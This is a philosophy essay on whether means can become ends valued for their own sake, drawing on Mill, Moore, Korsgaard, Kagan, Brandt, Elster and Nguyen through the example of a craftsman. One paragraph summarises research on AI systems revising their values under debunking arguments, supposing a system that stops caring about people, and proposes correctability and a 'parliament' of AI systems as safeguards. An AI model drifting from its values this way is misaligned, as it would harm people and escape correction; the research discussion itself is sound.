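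Retirement removes the wage and the job together, so what people do next is more informative. Nicole Maestas (2010) found that at least 26% of American retirees later went back to work, and that most of them had planned to do so before they retired. An unexpected shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain most of these returns, but the retirees may have wanted extra income, company or something to do. A retired joiner who keeps making furniture he doesn't need is more likely to have come to value the work for itself than one who takes a part-time job in a shop.

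Even the joiner may have loved wood from the start, and people who stay in a craft for decades are not typical of those who began it. Suppose 100 apprentices take up joinery. All of them want the wages, and 20 also love the work. Twenty years later, 15 of those 20 are still joiners, along with 15 of the other 80. Half of the remaining joiners love the work, compared with a fifth of the original apprentices, although nobody's feelings have changed.

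Short experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, but 15 minutes of memory tasks leave no time for what might matter most in a craft, such as developing a skill, joining a community or coming to think of oneself as a woodworker. Clay and colleagues did not test people again later, so their study can't show whether a weak effect after 15 minutes would grow over 20 years or disappear by the next day.

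Parenthood is even further from the laboratory, and most parents want their child's happiness for its own sake from early on. Step-parents are a more useful case, because a man may first look after his partner's daughter mainly to please his partner. If the couple separate and he still drives across the country to see the girl, with nothing to gain from her mother, his concern for her has outlasted his original reason for looking after her. He has come to want her company and welfare for their own sake, but not the effort of looking after her.

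To find out how often work changes in this way, researchers would have to ask apprentices in their first week whether they would carry on without pay, then follow all of them for years, including those who leave.

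## Can something useful become good for its own sake?

Allport's good workman refuses to do a slipshod job even when his standards cost him money. Suppose he learned to work carefully in order to earn a living, and now wants to work carefully for its own sake. He might still be wrong to care so much about a joint that nobody will ever see. Philosophers disagree about whether something that began as a means can become worth wanting for itself.

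### Mill on money and virtue

The best-known argument that it can comes from Mill, in *Utilitarianism*. Mill held that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. An obvious objection is that people also want virtue and money for themselves. Instead of denying this, he tried to fit it into his theory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

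1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Everyone desires happiness, so happiness is desirable as an end.
3. Money and virtue start out as means. Money has no more appeal of its own than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain.
4. People associate money and virtue with these benefits so strongly that they come to want them for themselves. Having them makes a person happy, and lacking them makes a person unhappy.
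5. Someone who wants a thing in this way wants it as a part of happiness.
6. So people desire nothing except happiness, its parts and the means to it.
7. Happiness is therefore the only thing desirable as an end.

In Step 1, Mill moves from what people want to what is worth wanting. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, not able to be desired. Miller (2019), in *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, replies that Mill was offering evidence rather than a strict proof. If happiness were not desirable, all of humanity would have made the same huge mistake, which seems unlikely. This defence is weaker for money, because most people may not love money for itself, so the misers who do could easily be mistaken.

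Moore's other main target was step 5. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) asked whether Mill really thought that "these actual coins" were part of anyone's pleasant feelings. If they were, Moore wrote, we might as well say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral. He thought Mill had called money a mere means to happiness, admitted that people want it for itself, and then tried to reconcile these claims by treating a means to an end as part of that end. In Moore's view, this destroyed the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's whole theory rested.

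Moore traced the confusion to the word "end", which can mean either what people desire or what is desirable. Someone who separates these meanings can say that a miser desires money as an end but that money is not desirable as an end. Mill could not easily say this, because step 1 makes people's desires the only evidence of what is desirable.

Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian, was more forgiving. He thought Mill had phrased the point loosely, as writers for a popular audience often do. In the same passage Mill also calls such things "sources" of happiness, which Sidgwick thought was what Mill meant. Most people value money for what it buys, but a miser also gets pleasure just from knowing he has it.

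Crisp (1997), in *The Proof and Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, turns this into probably the best reply on Mill's behalf. On this reading, the enjoyable experience of owning the coin or being generous becomes part of happiness, not the coin or the generous act itself. Likewise, when Mill calls music a part of happiness, he means the pleasure of music. That pleasure is in the listener's mind, so Moore's joke about the coins no longer applies. Miller reads Mill in much the same way.

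But this reply is incompatible with the claim that money becomes an end. If the miser really wants the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, his money is still a means to pleasure, though a different pleasure from the ones it used to buy. On this reading, if thieves emptied his vault and he never found out, he would have lost nothing that he wanted for its own sake.

Crisp thinks the argument fails even on this reading, because people want some things other than experiences. He adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A mother can choose for her children to succeed while she believes they have failed, or to fail while she believes they have succeeded. She may well choose their success, even though believing they have failed will make her miserable.

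Mill's verdict on the workman depends on how he feels about his work. Mill wrote that people who love virtue for itself enjoy being aware of it, feel pain at being without it, or both. If the workman enjoys knowing that a hidden joint is sound, that enjoyment is part of his happiness and good for its own sake. But Mill also described people who stick to their purposes after the pleasure has faded, or when the pain outweighs it. He called the will "the child of desire" and thought that habit could later control it instead.

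Mill did not think a habit was good in itself. If the workman keeps up his standards but gets no satisfaction from doing so, they are valuable only as a means, because they let customers rely on him and let him rely on himself.

### Why Mill preferred the love of virtue

In Mill's account, the love of money and the love of virtue arise by the same process and can be equally intense. He still wanted people to love virtue as strongly as possible, and accepted other acquired desires only until they did more harm than good to everyone's happiness. He argued that a love of money, power or fame often makes someone a danger to other people, while nothing makes a person a greater blessing to them than loving virtue for itself.

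Suppose a trader's love of money gives him 10 units of happiness and his hard bargaining reduces other people's happiness by 4. Mill would accept this. If the trader's love of money grows until he gains 12 units and other people lose 15, Mill would want it curbed, even though the trader is happier than before. These judgments depend on giving everyone's happiness equal weight, which Crisp argues Mill assumed rather than proved.

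Mill thought life would be poor if people could enjoy only what satisfied their original desires. In his view, acquired pleasures can last longer than the original ones, fill more of a life and even be more intense.

Mill also thought that people should love virtue for itself, even in particular cases where it doesn't bring its usual benefits, because a society of such people would be happier overall. Someone who is honest only because honesty is usually beneficial has no reason to be honest when it isn't.

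Careful workmanship seems closer to virtue than to money in this respect. Customers benefit from sound furniture, and nobody is worse off because a joint fits well. But if a workman spent all winter perfecting a front door while the family waiting for it shivered behind a sheet of plastic, his love of good work would have gone further than Mill approved.

Mill's argument gives a reason to want people to love certain things, but it doesn't settle whether those things have value of their own. If societies were happier when people thought of virtue as a tool, Mill would have had to recommend that attitude instead.

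### Final value without intrinsic value

Moore thought that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, which seems to rule out a means ever becoming good for its own sake. Fletcher (2008) explains in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value* that, for Moore, a thing must have the same intrinsic value at all times and in all circumstances, and anything exactly like it must have that same value. On this view, if a devoted joiner and a machine cut identical joints, the joints have the same intrinsic value, and neither becomes better because someone grows fond of it.

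This settles the question only if intrinsic value is the same as final value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused two distinctions. One is between final and instrumental goods, or ends and means. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from elsewhere. If the two distinctions are separate, a thing could get its value from elsewhere and still be good for its own sake.

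Korsgaard argued that people can value a mink coat partly for its own sake, on condition that coats are useful. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, and they might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. But nobody would think about coats if human beings didn't feel the cold. She thought people could value handsome china and beautifully enamelled frying pans in the same way.

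The workman's joints are rather like the frying pans. His standards no longer earn him anything, but his chairs are still useful. On Korsgaard's view, a well-cut joint could be good for its own sake as long as people have a use for furniture, whether or not anyone pays extra for it.

Korsgaard's distinction gives Mill another way to answer Moore. She denied that something good only because it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. Virtue might instead be good for its own sake on the condition that it is pleasant, just as the coat is on the condition that it is useful. Mill could then say literally that virtue becomes an end, but he would have to give up his claim that pleasure is the only end.

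Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree with Korsgaard that final value need not be intrinsic, but reject her suggestion that a thing's value comes from outside it if it is good because people take an interest in it. They think this confuses the features that make a thing good with whatever makes those features count. In their chess analogy, a move is legal because of the position on the board, but the position matters only because of conventions that people have adopted.

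Likewise, the workman's concern for good joints might give them their value, while everything he values about them, such as their strength and close fit, belongs to the joints themselves. Their value would then still be intrinsic in Moore's sense. If someone asked him why a joint was worth cutting well, he would point to its fit, not to his own concern for good joints.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give a clearer case of final value that is not intrinsic, which is the value of things that people prize for their history or their relation to something else. Princess Diana's dress is valuable because it belonged to her, although a copy could look identical. Other examples are Napoleon's hat, a gun from the battle of Verdun and a wilderness that humans have never touched.

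Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. They say the wish for that connection may explain how people came to value the dress without being what they now value it for. Allport had similarly called the bond between an adult motive and its origin historical rather than functional. The wilderness is a clearer example, because people can value it even if nobody will ever be able to visit it.

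In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) goes further and suggests that a thing's value as an end may depend partly on its usefulness as a means. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared enslaved people in the rebelling states free. Kagan suggests that people could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of that past use, and that the world would lose something of value if someone destroyed it.

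The pen is a means that may have become good for its own sake, seemingly because what it helped to do was important. Its usefulness alone cannot explain the change, since people have signed useful documents with millions of pens, and nobody thinks that a pen used to sign an ordinary lease belongs in a museum. If so, the workman's standards do not gain final value merely because they once helped him pay his rent. They might gain it if they had helped keep a dying craft alive through a century of cheap factory furniture.

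### The thing or the wider situation?

A follower of Moore can accept that the pen's history matters but deny that the pen itself has final value. On this view, the value belongs to a wider state of affairs, the existence of a pen with this history. The history is outside the pen but part of that state of affairs, so the value is still intrinsic.

If only states of affairs had value, values would be simpler to compare and add up. That idea also fits the view that being valuable means being worth preferring. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange usually prefers eating or having the apple, and both are states of affairs.

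Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is good, not the other way round. They also find it hard to say which state of affairs would have the value in the case of the dress: that it exists, that it goes on existing or that nobody wilfully destroys it. People can also treasure the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. They can respond to valuable things by cherishing, protecting or respecting them, as well as by preferring that they exist. Kagan is more sympathetic to the wider-state reply and seems to think it might work.

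The disagreement matters less for acquired ends than it may appear, because both sides allow a thing's history to affect what is good, which would be impossible if we had to judge the thing by itself. If the value lies in a wider state of affairs, the good might be the workman's practising a craft he has spent his life mastering, rather than the joint or the craft alone.

Tucker raises a more serious difficulty in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. If the pen has final value, that is because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good. So the pen's value depends on the value of something else, and Tucker argues that a thing's final value cannot depend on anything else's value in this way. He says the same of the coat, whose value depends on the value of keeping warm, and of the dress, which would have a different value if Diana had been a villain. He admits that the argument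 does not clearly apply to the wilderness.

Tucker concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, which a thing has for particular people because it stirs their feelings. He does not think this makes their value unimportant. On this view, careful work could matter to the workman as a letter from an old friend might, but that would not mean his hidden joints make the world better from an impartial point of view.

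Tucker's argument is strong against philosophers who define final value as value that doesn't depend on the value of anything else. It is less convincing if we use the ordinary idea of valuing something for its own sake. Emancipation may explain why Lincoln's pen is worth keeping, but nobody keeps the pen in order to free anyone. Korsgaard and Kagan still need to explain how a thing can get its value from something else without being good for the sake of that other thing. Until they do, their examples show at most that people value some old or useful things as more than tools.

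### The usefulness of having ends

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that having final ends is itself useful, because we need them in order to have anything worthwhile to do. Someone who wanted nothing for its own sake would have no reason to pursue anything as a means either. They might be comfortable and free from pain, but their life would lack meaningful activity.

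Having a final end is therefore useful because the person does not treat it as a mere means. Working toward the end also becomes more than a means, since having something important to do is part of what makes a life meaningful. Frankfurt thought people choosing an end should consider both how good it is in itself and what a life spent pursuing it would be like. A slightly less valuable end might be the better choice if it called for more varied and absorbing work.

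On this view, the workman's standards may be worth keeping even though they no longer pay. They give him reasons to plan, practise, choose his timber and fix his mistakes. If he dropped them without replacing them, he might earn more money but have nothing he cared about doing with it.

But any demanding end would give the workman something to do, even counting blades of grass. Frankfurt's argument is a reason to have some ends, and it supports the workman's present ones only to the extent that they would be hard to replace. Crisp suggests what might be missing from the grass-counter's life. He includes accomplishment among the things that make life worth living, and he thinks it requires more than success at whatever one sets out to do. It also involves reaching a high level of moral, intellectual or physical ability. A master joiner has a much better claim to that than someone who counts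 blades of grass.

In *The Paradox of the End*, Landau describes a problem with valuing ends for the direction they give our lives. If reaching an end takes that direction away, we have a reason to try to reach it and also a reason not to. The striving is then the real end, and the goal is a means to it. A climber with a single mountain to climb may face this problem at the summit. The workman mostly avoids it, because when he finishes one cabinet there is always another to make.

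In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) explains how a person could rationally choose a final end. He imagines a teenager, Kate, who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career to devote herself to. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end.

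Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so someone who chooses surgery in order to have a career can still pursue it for its own sake. He says he may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it doesn't follow that he will lose interest in writing when he retires. Similarly, a student might choose philosophy partly because she expects to come to love it.

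Kate's career also differs from an ordinary means because she still has a reason to pursue it after her earlier goal disappears. If she wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to be a surgeon. But her goal of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, and her new goals as a surgeon take its place. Schmidtz accepts that some people go on treating their careers as a way to make money or keep busy, and whether a particular person does so is a question for psychology.

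The workman may have adopted high standards because they brought in customers and because he wanted a trade he could take seriously. If the customers leave, one of those original reasons is gone, but he may now have different reasons for keeping the standards. Schmidtz thinks people can judge the ends they have chosen by the ends they have without choosing them, such as surviving and being good at what they do. Careful joinery serves the workman's wish to be competent, but it would conflict with his wish to survive if it left him unable to buy food.

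But a good reason for acquiring an end does not guarantee that the end is good. Kate might also have met her need for a vocation by joining a gang of expert burglars and learning to love the work. Schmidtz shows that it can be reasonable to turn something into a final end, but this does not settle whether it then has final value.

### Dewey's objection to the distinction

All these views assume that means and ends are different, even if one thing can be both. The American philosopher John Dewey denied that there was a fixed line between them. In works including *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that whatever we achieve becomes a means to what we do next, and that a means is our aim while we are working on it. A joiner aims to cut a joint, which will hold together a drawer in a desk where someone will write. For Dewey, Hume's chain of whys need not stop at something that is good regardless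 of what leads to it or follows from it.

Dewey concluded that nobody can judge an end sensibly without considering the means. He illustrated this with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. After that, they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Their mistake is to judge the pork without considering the houses they destroy to get it.

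In *Art as Experience* (1934), Dewey also separated means that stay outside a result from means that become part of it. Bricks and mortar become part of a house, whereas scaffolding comes down when the house is finished. This distinction makes some sense of Mill's claim that a means can become a part of its end. Moore was right that coins are not part of a pleasure, and their owner gives them up when he buys something. But the workman's care becomes part of the furniture he makes, and a desk would be different without it.

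We can learn from Dewey without giving up the distinction between means and ends. Perry, in *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, agrees that means constantly become ends and ends become means. People can eat to live or live to eat, and play games for fun or for money. But Perry concludes only that any interest can play either role, not that the roles are the same. Someone who plays chess for money may make the same moves as someone who plays for fun, but only the person playing for money has a reason to stop when the prize money runs out.

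If the workman began to lose his home because of his standards, Dewey would advise him to rethink the standards themselves, because he could never judge their worth apart from the rest of his life. On Korsgaard's view, he might be right to start doing quicker, rougher work and still be giving up something good for its own sake.

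## When is an acquired end a mistake?

The workman learned to cut careful joints because customers paid for them, and those customers have gone. A sceptic could argue that he should have lost his love of careful work too, because he acquired it for its usefulness and nothing supports it now that it is no longer useful. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which tries to discredit an attitude by explaining where it came from.

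Dale and Saad (2024) explain the logic with a thought experiment in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But the pill would have given you the belief whether or not it was true, so you have no justification for it until you find other evidence.

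### Does an end's origin count against it?

The comparison with the pill treats a desire like a belief. Hume held that a desire, unlike a belief about baobabs, does not represent the world, so it cannot be true or false. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) defends a modern version of this view. He imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap to get a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She can give no further reason for this, but Hubin points out that nobody can give a further reason for wanting to avoid pain either. We can ask what caused such a desire, what would satisfy it and what it leads to, but it has no supporting reasons that could stop applying.

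So the sceptic's argument works only against means. If the workman still cuts careful joints to attract customers, he should stop once he notices that the customers have gone. If he now wants to cut them for their own sake, their usefulness explains how he came to want this but is no longer his reason for wanting it.

Some philosophers think a desire can be irrational in itself. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Hubin denies that even this is irrational, since the man could ask the rest of us to justify caring about every day of the week. But Parfit was objecting to what the man wants, and would presumably have objected just as much if the man had been born that way, so his example doesn't help someone who wants to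 criticise a desire for its history.

The sceptic has a better argument. Besides wanting to work carefully, the workman probably believes that careful work is worth doing for its own sake, and on many views that belief can be false. Customers would have rewarded him for careful joints whether or not such joints have final value, just as the pill would have worked whether or not baobabs grow in Australia. He therefore needs some other evidence for his belief. Unlike the person who took the pill, he has decades of experience of what careful work is like. The sceptic may reply, correctly, that people easily find good in things they love, but this is a reason for the workman to check his judgement rather than drop it.

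The argument could also discredit every human end, because they all have some such origin. Parents who loved their children probably left more descendants, and children learn to value honesty partly because adults praise them for it. If we rejected every end that began this way, we would have none left to judge the others by. Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which attack all values of some kind, from local ones, which attack particular values. They regard the global ones as the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what we believe.

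A local argument has to show that one value came from a worse source than the rest. Some philosophers have argued, for example, that evolution undermines selfish values but not a concern for everyone's welfare. A similar argument seems hard to make about the workman. Learning to value good joints because customers paid for them does not seem worse than learning to value honesty because adults praised it.

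### What would follow if origins did undermine values

A successful debunking argument would not show that a value is wrong, but Dale and Saad say it should make us less confident in that value. How much this matters, they say, depends on how far off our values are likely to be. Acting on values that came from sound reflection using slightly crude categories should turn out tolerably well, while acting on deeply mistaken values could be a disaster.

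Dale and Saad show that a value's history could count against it even if moral facts depend on our own attitudes. Such dependence does protect some rules. Nobody could debunk the rules of etiquette by showing that they came from custom, because custom is what makes them the rules. But suppose that what is right is whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. Suppose also that people would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong if they learned how humans evolved to feel this way. That history would then be evidence against the belief.

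Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with AI systems, which may change their values in response to debunking arguments. A system might learn to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice grew out of tribal instincts. It might then also stop caring about friends and family, since that concern has similar roots. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later. A bad response to these arguments could make a safe system dangerous, but a good one would not fix a system that was already dangerous. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

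Similar caution seems sensible for people. The workman can keep his standards for another year and still drop them later, but if he gives them up because of a clever argument, he may find it hard to care again. The origin of an end is a reason to examine it more closely, and philosophers have proposed several ways to do so.

Four examples help compare these tests. A miser learned thrift when he was destitute, and now wants his hoard for its own sake. A mother first looked after her baby out of duty, and now loves the child. A compulsive hand-washer began washing to avoid infection, and now spends three hours a day at the sink, although he knows it does no good and wishes he could stop. A walker bought a step counter to improve her health, and now wants to reach 12,000 steps every day even when her knees hurt.

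### Brandt's test

The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought facts could show that a desire is irrational. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a process called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at suitable moments. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt ruled out rewards, punishments, loaded language, relaxation techniques and the influence of anyone's prestige, because he wanted only facts and logic to influence the person's desires.

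Brandt applied the test to things people want for their own sake. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes the kinds of desire Brandt thought mistaken. Some rest on false beliefs, as when someone wants to become a stockbroker to please parents who would rather their child were happy. Others come from advertising, cultural prejudice or generalising too far; for example, someone bitten by one dog may avoid all dogs. Brandt also included desires produced by severe childhood deprivation, such as a drive to pile up wealth after growing up poor.

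If Brandt was right, the miser should lose interest in his hoard after picturing often enough how secure he is. Piper doubts he would. Thinking about his early poverty might make him even prouder of his fortune, or the desire might be too deep in his character to change.

Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would weaken it. If the miser's love of money survives, it counts as rational. Piper finds this unhelpful, because we would still have to guess what would happen under conditions that nobody has tried. Sennett objects that the most stubborn desires would then be the most likely to count as rational. An alcoholic may have lost his family, job and friends, understand exactly why, and still want to drink. His desire counts as rational, and so does the hand-washer's wish to wash, if knowing the facts doesn't weaken it. Brandt accepted that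 some desires learned firmly in early life would count as rational for this reason. Sennett suggests that we might do better to call such desires neither rational nor irrational.

Other desires might fail the test even though nothing is wrong with them. Hubin gives the example of someone who would like tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. This shows that he is squeamish, not that he is irrational to want tripe. Hubin argues that we should ask whether the facts *ought* to extinguish a desire, rather than whether they would. This seems to be the most serious objection to Brandt, because it would require a separate standard for which changes in desire are justified, and Brandt had hoped to do without one.

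It is also unclear why someone should care about having an irrational desire. Brandt argued that most people prefer to have rational desires and that irrational ones tend to have bad consequences, but he admitted that this would not persuade someone uninterested in happiness or in avoiding inner conflict.

### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which shift, without the person noticing, to fit what the person can get. He contrasted them with deliberate efforts to be content with what one has. Someone making such an effort is more likely to look for the good in what is available than to belittle what is out of reach, as the fox does.

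Elster suggested looking at what happens when a person's options change. Suppose a man prefers the city while he lives there, comes to prefer the country after he moves, and prefers the city again when he goes back. He has probably been adapting to wherever he lived. If he had learned something about country life that made it better for him, he should still prefer it after returning to the city.

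Elster thought that necessity cannot be what shapes a want if the person is free to act otherwise. The mother's love looks suspect at first by this test, because she grew to love a baby she could not easily have left. But in Allport's version, the law may later release her from any obligation, and she stays even though the grown child keeps draining her money and strength. Her love then passes the test, because she is free to leave.

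The miser probably passes Elster's test too. He may have learned to despise comfort when he could not afford it, but he can afford it now and still despises it. The test is good at finding preferences that depend on a person's present limits, but it can easily miss one that began as sour grapes and persisted after those limits were gone.

The best objection is that adapting to limits is often wise. Someone who cannot have children may come to love a life that leaves more time for friends and work, and her lack of choice doesn't seem to make that love a mistake. Many disabled people say they are happy with their lives, and other people sometimes dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that this dismissal assumes that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. We need some idea of what is good for a person before we can decide which adaptations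 are mistakes.

### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who went on a long European holiday with an old friend. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their Fitbits gave them a clear score for walking, but they had no such score for art or friendship.

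Nguyen calls it value capture when someone with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Before American law schools had rankings, for example, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once a magazine began publishing rankings, many instead aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

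Using a number as a guide is different from value capture. A woman might aim for 12,000 steps a day because "feeling well" is too vague to act on, but check every few months whether she feels better, and keep, change or drop the target accordingly. In value capture, she no longer checks. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that purpose. In these cases, a means seems to have become an end.

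Nguyen thinks the trouble with the target is that it is likely to fit the person badly. Coming from outside isn't the trouble, since people get most of their values from others. Nor is a lack of consent, since many people buy a step counter because they want it to change their behaviour. People improve their ends by noticing boredom, dread or delight and adjusting. For example, a friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz, and Nguyen gradually came to love it in a different way from the friend. Nguyen also took up rock climbing with the usual aim of climbing harder and harder routes, was miserable, and became happy after switching to elegant ones.

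An official measure is hard to adjust in this way because it has to mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen compares two old English measures of land. A hide was the amount needed to support a family, so it was larger in poor country than in a fertile valley, and only local people could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which is useful to a distant official but doesn't show how many people the land will feed. Similarly, a walker who cares only about steps has a goal that is easy to count but doesn't take account of the state of her knees.

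But a ready-made goal sometimes suits the person who adopts it. Nguyen accepts that some climbers thrive on trying to reach the next grade of difficulty, and that a score can help people who lack the willpower to exercise. If the walker would otherwise spend her evenings on the sofa, she may be better off with her obsession. So when someone has come to base their decisions on a number, there is reason to ask how well it suits them, and we can judge that only by how their life goes while they pursue it.

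### Endorsement on reflection

A simpler approach is to ask the person. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. The craving is part of his psychology, but he does not identify with it. Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a desire gives someone a reason to act only if they can endorse acting on it when they reflect.

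This test is the most convincing on the hand-washer, who fails it because he wants to be rid of his urge to wash. The mother passes if she thinks about how her love began and is glad of it. The test also lets people judge their own lives, so an observer can't overrule them because of how their desires arose.

Its main weakness is that whatever changed the person's desire may also have changed the standards they use to judge it. Nguyen notes that people whose values have been captured can be wholehearted, like a businessman entirely devoted to making money. They feel no conflict, because the concerns that might have caused one have faded. The walker may look back on a year of missed dinners and feel proud of her record.

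People can also endorse something other than what guides them. Nguyen describes an academic who sincerely says she cares about truth and understanding but judges each of her papers by how often others cite it. If we asked her to reflect on her values, she would endorse the search for truth and overlook the citation counts. To test the end she is really pursuing, we would have to ask her about citations.

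Failing the test doesn't prove that an end is a mistake either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and he condemns himself when he reflects on it. His loyalty to Jim fails the test, but the mistake is in the beliefs he uses to judge it.

### Where the tests disagree

| Person | Brandt: would the desire survive the facts? | Elster: is it free of present limits? | Nguyen: is it free of a ready-made measure? | Endorsement: does the person stand by it? |
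|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miser | Unclear, since reflection could weaken his desire or strengthen it | Probably, because he could now afford to spend | No, if the size of his fortune has replaced what he wanted it for | Yes, if he is proud of his thrift |
| Mother | Probably, because she already knows her child's faults | Not at first, but yes once she is free to leave | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-washer | Yes, if the facts make no difference | Yes | Yes | No |
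| Walker | Perhaps not, if she pictures her damaged knees often enough | Yes | No | Yes, while she remains wholehearted |

Counting how many tests an end passes is a poor way to decide whether it is a mistake. The hand-washer passes three of the tests, more than the walker does, although his condition is probably the worst of the four. He passes Brandt's test because facts do not change his urge, Elster's because he never lacked alternatives, and Nguyen's because he has no outside measure of when his hands are clean. It is also doubtful that washing is an end for him, since he may do it only to relieve anxiety.

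The tests give almost the reverse results for the walker. She is happy with her goal, so asking whether she endorses it reveals nothing wrong. Nguyen's test works better because it compares the goal with the richer idea of health she started with. It would be useless for someone who had developed harmful ends entirely on their own.

How an end began can help us choose which test to rely on. If poverty produced the miser's thrift, we should check whether he still expects to be poor and what he does when he can safely spend. If the walker's goal came from a device, we should check whether the goal suits her. If someone had no alternative, we can see what they do when one appears.

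Hubin's view suggests that we can also judge an end by its effect on everything else the person wants. He holds that any desire for something for its own sake gives a person some reason to act on it, but that they may have a stronger reason to get rid of the desire if it frustrates their other desires. The hand-washer loses three hours a day that he would rather spend on almost anything else. If the walker still wants friends and working knees, she is giving up too much for her steps. The mother's love may also frustrate some of her other desires, but she would not give up her child to satisfy them.

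This seems the most useful general standard, because it does not depend on how persistent a desire is or where it came from. But it gives little reason to call a miser mistaken if he no longer wants anything except money, because his hoarding frustrates no other desire. To criticize him, we would have to say that friendship or comfort would be good for him even though he does not want them, and Hubin doubts that reason alone requires anyone to accept such a standard.

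### Keeping what one already cherishes

An end can pass all these tests without being the best one available. Suppose the workman could learn to love making violins, and this would be slightly more worthwhile than making furniture. If only the amount of value mattered, he should switch.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argued that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and that it may have a special connection to us. He also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this treated the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

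The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses it as a condition for replacing one thing with another:

value of the new thing − value of the old thing > extra weight of the old thing because it exists

Say that furniture-making is worth 10 to the workman and has an extra weight of 3. He should turn down violins if they are worth 12, since the gain is only 2, but accept them if they are worth 14.

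Bader points out a difficulty. Before the switch, furniture counts for 13 and violins for 12, so the workman should oppose switching. But once he switches, violins will exist in his life and gain an extra weight of their own. If that weight is also 3, violins will count for 15, more than furniture did before, and he should be glad he switched.

A matching bias against existing bad things would be even stranger. If something had a value of −10 and the bias added −3, it would count as −13, so replacing it with something worth −12 would look like an improvement. The replacement would then count as −15, and something worth −14 would look better still. A person could keep making things worse this way while approving of every step. Bader concludes that treating existing things as having a status we should respect is more promising than adding to their value.

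Cohen was writing about valuable things, such as statues and his Oxford college, rather than about people's ends. His point about personal connections applies to ends more easily than his point about particular things. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose view Nebel discusses, thinks that we have reason to preserve something if it is worth valuing and we do value it. We cannot be attached to a replacement that does not yet exist. On this view, the workman's years at the bench give him a reason to stay with furniture, and a newcomer choosing between the two crafts would not have that reason.

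Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, goes further, arguing that people become attached even to things of roughly neutral value and that losing them hurts. Quigley also argues that someone always looking for an improvement may be less happy than someone content with what they have, even if the search usually succeeds. A person ready to leave their spouse for anyone slightly better would miss much of what makes a marriage good. But Quigley adds that people can also be too accepting, for example by putting up with too many faults in a relationship.

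*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) argues that many such cases can be explained without a special bias, because people who want to bring about the most value can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A slightly finer statue might then be worth less overall than the old one, much as a new pen would be worth less than Lincoln's. This account would also avoid Bader's problem with the workman, since violins would not acquire thirty years of history on the day he switched.

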